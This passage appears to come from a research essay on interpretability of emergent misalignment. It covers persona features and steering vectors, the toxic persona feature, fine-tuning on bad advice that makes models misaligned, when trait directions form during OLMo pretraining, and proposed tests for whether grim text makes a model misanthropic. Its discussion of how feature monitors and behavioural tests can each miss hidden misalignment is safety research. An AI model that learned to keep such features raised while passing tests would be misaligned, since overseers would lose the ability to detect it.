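However, the feature was strongly active even though the quotations appear in text written to condemn them. The editor introduces the transcripts as "disturbing, often harrowing reading", and the report on the student joke is about an award that shames people for sexism. The feature seems to respond to the character who is speaking, regardless of the author's opinion of that character. A filter based on it would probably flag trial transcripts and serious histories that quote perpetrators, and it might miss a slave trader's ledger, which has no offensive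 speaker.

None of the five passages argues that people in general are bad. They are also evidence about what activates the feature now, not about where GPT-4o learned it. The model may have learned most of it from fan fiction and then applied it to the airmen. To find out, someone would have to train a model without one kind of text or the other.

Vetter and colleagues searched more broadly, using 23 features from four smaller models and a million web documents. The documents that most activated the features included descriptions of villains on fan sites, opinion posts about politics and morality, and first-person accounts of abuse. Testimony from victims can therefore activate these features too.

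The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the 1,000 documents that most activated each feature. The feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, even though human-written text didn't reliably make the models misaligned. The generated question-and-answer pairs did so reliably, and they raised Gemma 3's misalignment rate to 10.4%. The rate was 4.0% for pairs based on random documents, so the content mattered as well as the format.

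These results are a reason for caution about monitoring, because a feature can rise without the assistant becoming hostile. Behavioural tests have the opposite problem, because a model can behave normally while a feature is still raised. In OpenAI's experiments, training on 5% bad data raised the toxic persona feature, but the model gave no misaligned answers in the tests. OpenAI also trained a model that insecure code had made misaligned on correct health advice. Its misalignment rate fell to 0.5%, but the feature didn't return to its original level. If post-training hid the effect of the massacre archive, a measurement like this might still detect it.

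### When trait directions form

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* examines when a model first represents traits like these. It extracts vectors for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) from 17 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the prompts describe a man called Alex as malicious or kind, and the model continues sentences about him, such as one that begins with Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet.

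Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens, the equivalent of nearly 100,000 books of 100,000 words each. The model may have represented the traits earlier, but the method works only once a model can write coherent sentences. Traits formed at different speeds. Steering toward evil was close to full strength by about 12 billion tokens, while humour was still barely steerable at the end of pretraining.

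Random directions of the same strength had almost no effect. The early vectors could still steer the finished assistant, but the cosine similarity between the earliest vectors and their counterparts at the end of pretraining was only about 0.3, an angle of roughly 70 degrees. The evil character that the model wrote also changed, and harm done for pleasure became more common. In a second model, Apertus-8B, evil vectors taken before 13 trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant, so the early direction doesn't always remain usable.

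### What early formation means for order

The paper argues that the earliest stages of pretraining are a natural place to intervene. But its experiments never changed the training text, and a model that can portray a trait doesn't necessarily lean toward it by default. The results therefore don't establish that a model's character is fixed in the first fraction of a percent of training, or that grim text is most dangerous then.

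In the invented model, the direction *v* could stay at (3, 4) throughout training while the score on neutral questions moved from 1.2 to 2.6 and back. The direction shows that the model distinguishes a misanthrope from a friendly person, while the score measures the model's default outlook, which later text could change long after the direction has formed. The late stories in Tice and colleagues' experiments had large effects on base models, which presumably could represent good and bad characters by then.

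Post-training also changes how readily a trait appears. In OLMo, training on example conversations made the model harder to steer toward impoliteness, but it became harder to steer toward evil and sycophancy only when it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of finished open models, likewise found that their default traits reflect their training.

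Researchers could test order directly by placing the same archive at the start, in the middle or at the end of pretraining and recording the score on neutral questions for every saved version of the model. They would need to repeat this with documents about canal traffic as a control, because activations also reflect how recently a model learned something. If the score rose soon after the archive and then fell back, the text would have had a temporary effect, even though the model could represent misanthropy the whole time.

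### Evil is not the same as contempt for people

The OLMo study defines evil as actively seeking to harm or manipulate people, or to make them suffer, so a model's outlook toward humanity could worsen without its evil score changing. For example, a dutiful nurse who expects every patient to lie doesn't fit this definition, but has a much worse outlook than a con artist who fits it and thinks that most people are honest and trusting.

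Wu and Shi found a direction that suits a study of outlook better, because it measures how a model explains other people's conduct. It runs from prosocial motives to competitive ones. Pushing a model along it changed how strongly the model attributed competitive motives to people but hardly affected its ratings of prosocial motives. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) built a hostility vector from encounters between members of different groups in places such as offices and cafés. That vector is more relevant to prejudice than to misanthropy, because a model could be hostile to outsiders and think well of everyone else.

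Researchers could build a misanthropy vector by contrasting two equally calm descriptions of Alex, one as someone who trusts strangers and one as someone who despises them. They could then check the vector with the trust game. Steering along it should reduce how much a model sends to people but not how much it sends to a machine.

A claim that the archive made a model misanthropic should hold for several vectors built in different ways, because the vector for a trait can depend on the text used to extract it. The OLMo researchers extracted the evil direction from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. Each vector could steer the model, but every pair had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The vector from character descriptions brought out more evil in response to wounded pride, and the one from dialogues brought out more harm in the name of an ideal. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering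 Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also found that different kinds of prompt produce different directions for the same behaviour.

### Whether training takes the same route

Even if steering a model along a misanthropy vector and training it on the archive both make it send strangers less money, the training may work through a different mechanism, such as lowering the model's forecast of how much strangers will return.

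OpenAI has stronger evidence for a shared route. The toxic persona feature rose during harmful training, and lowering it afterwards reduced the harm. The researchers also raised the feature in the original model and measured how well the model predicted the training data. This made every bad-advice dataset easier to predict and almost every good-advice dataset harder. Training rewards better prediction, so training on bad advice directly favors strengthening this feature. Researchers could run the same check on the four accounts of Orvel without training a model. If raising the feature made the perpetrator's memoir easier to predict and the chronicle harder, training on the memoir would be more likely to strengthen the feature than training on the chronicle.

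Even in experiments on bad advice, the match is only partial. Vetter and colleagues found that in two of their four models, the features that caused the most misalignment when raised didn't reliably remove it when lowered. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared the attention heads, which move information between words, of separately fine-tuned models. Three of the five most important locations were the same in every model, but activations copied between models at those locations were only partial substitutes for the originals.

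A stronger test would train a model on the archive while holding its score along the misanthropy vector at its original value. If the model still sent strangers less money afterwards, the archive must have lowered its trust in some way other than by changing that score.
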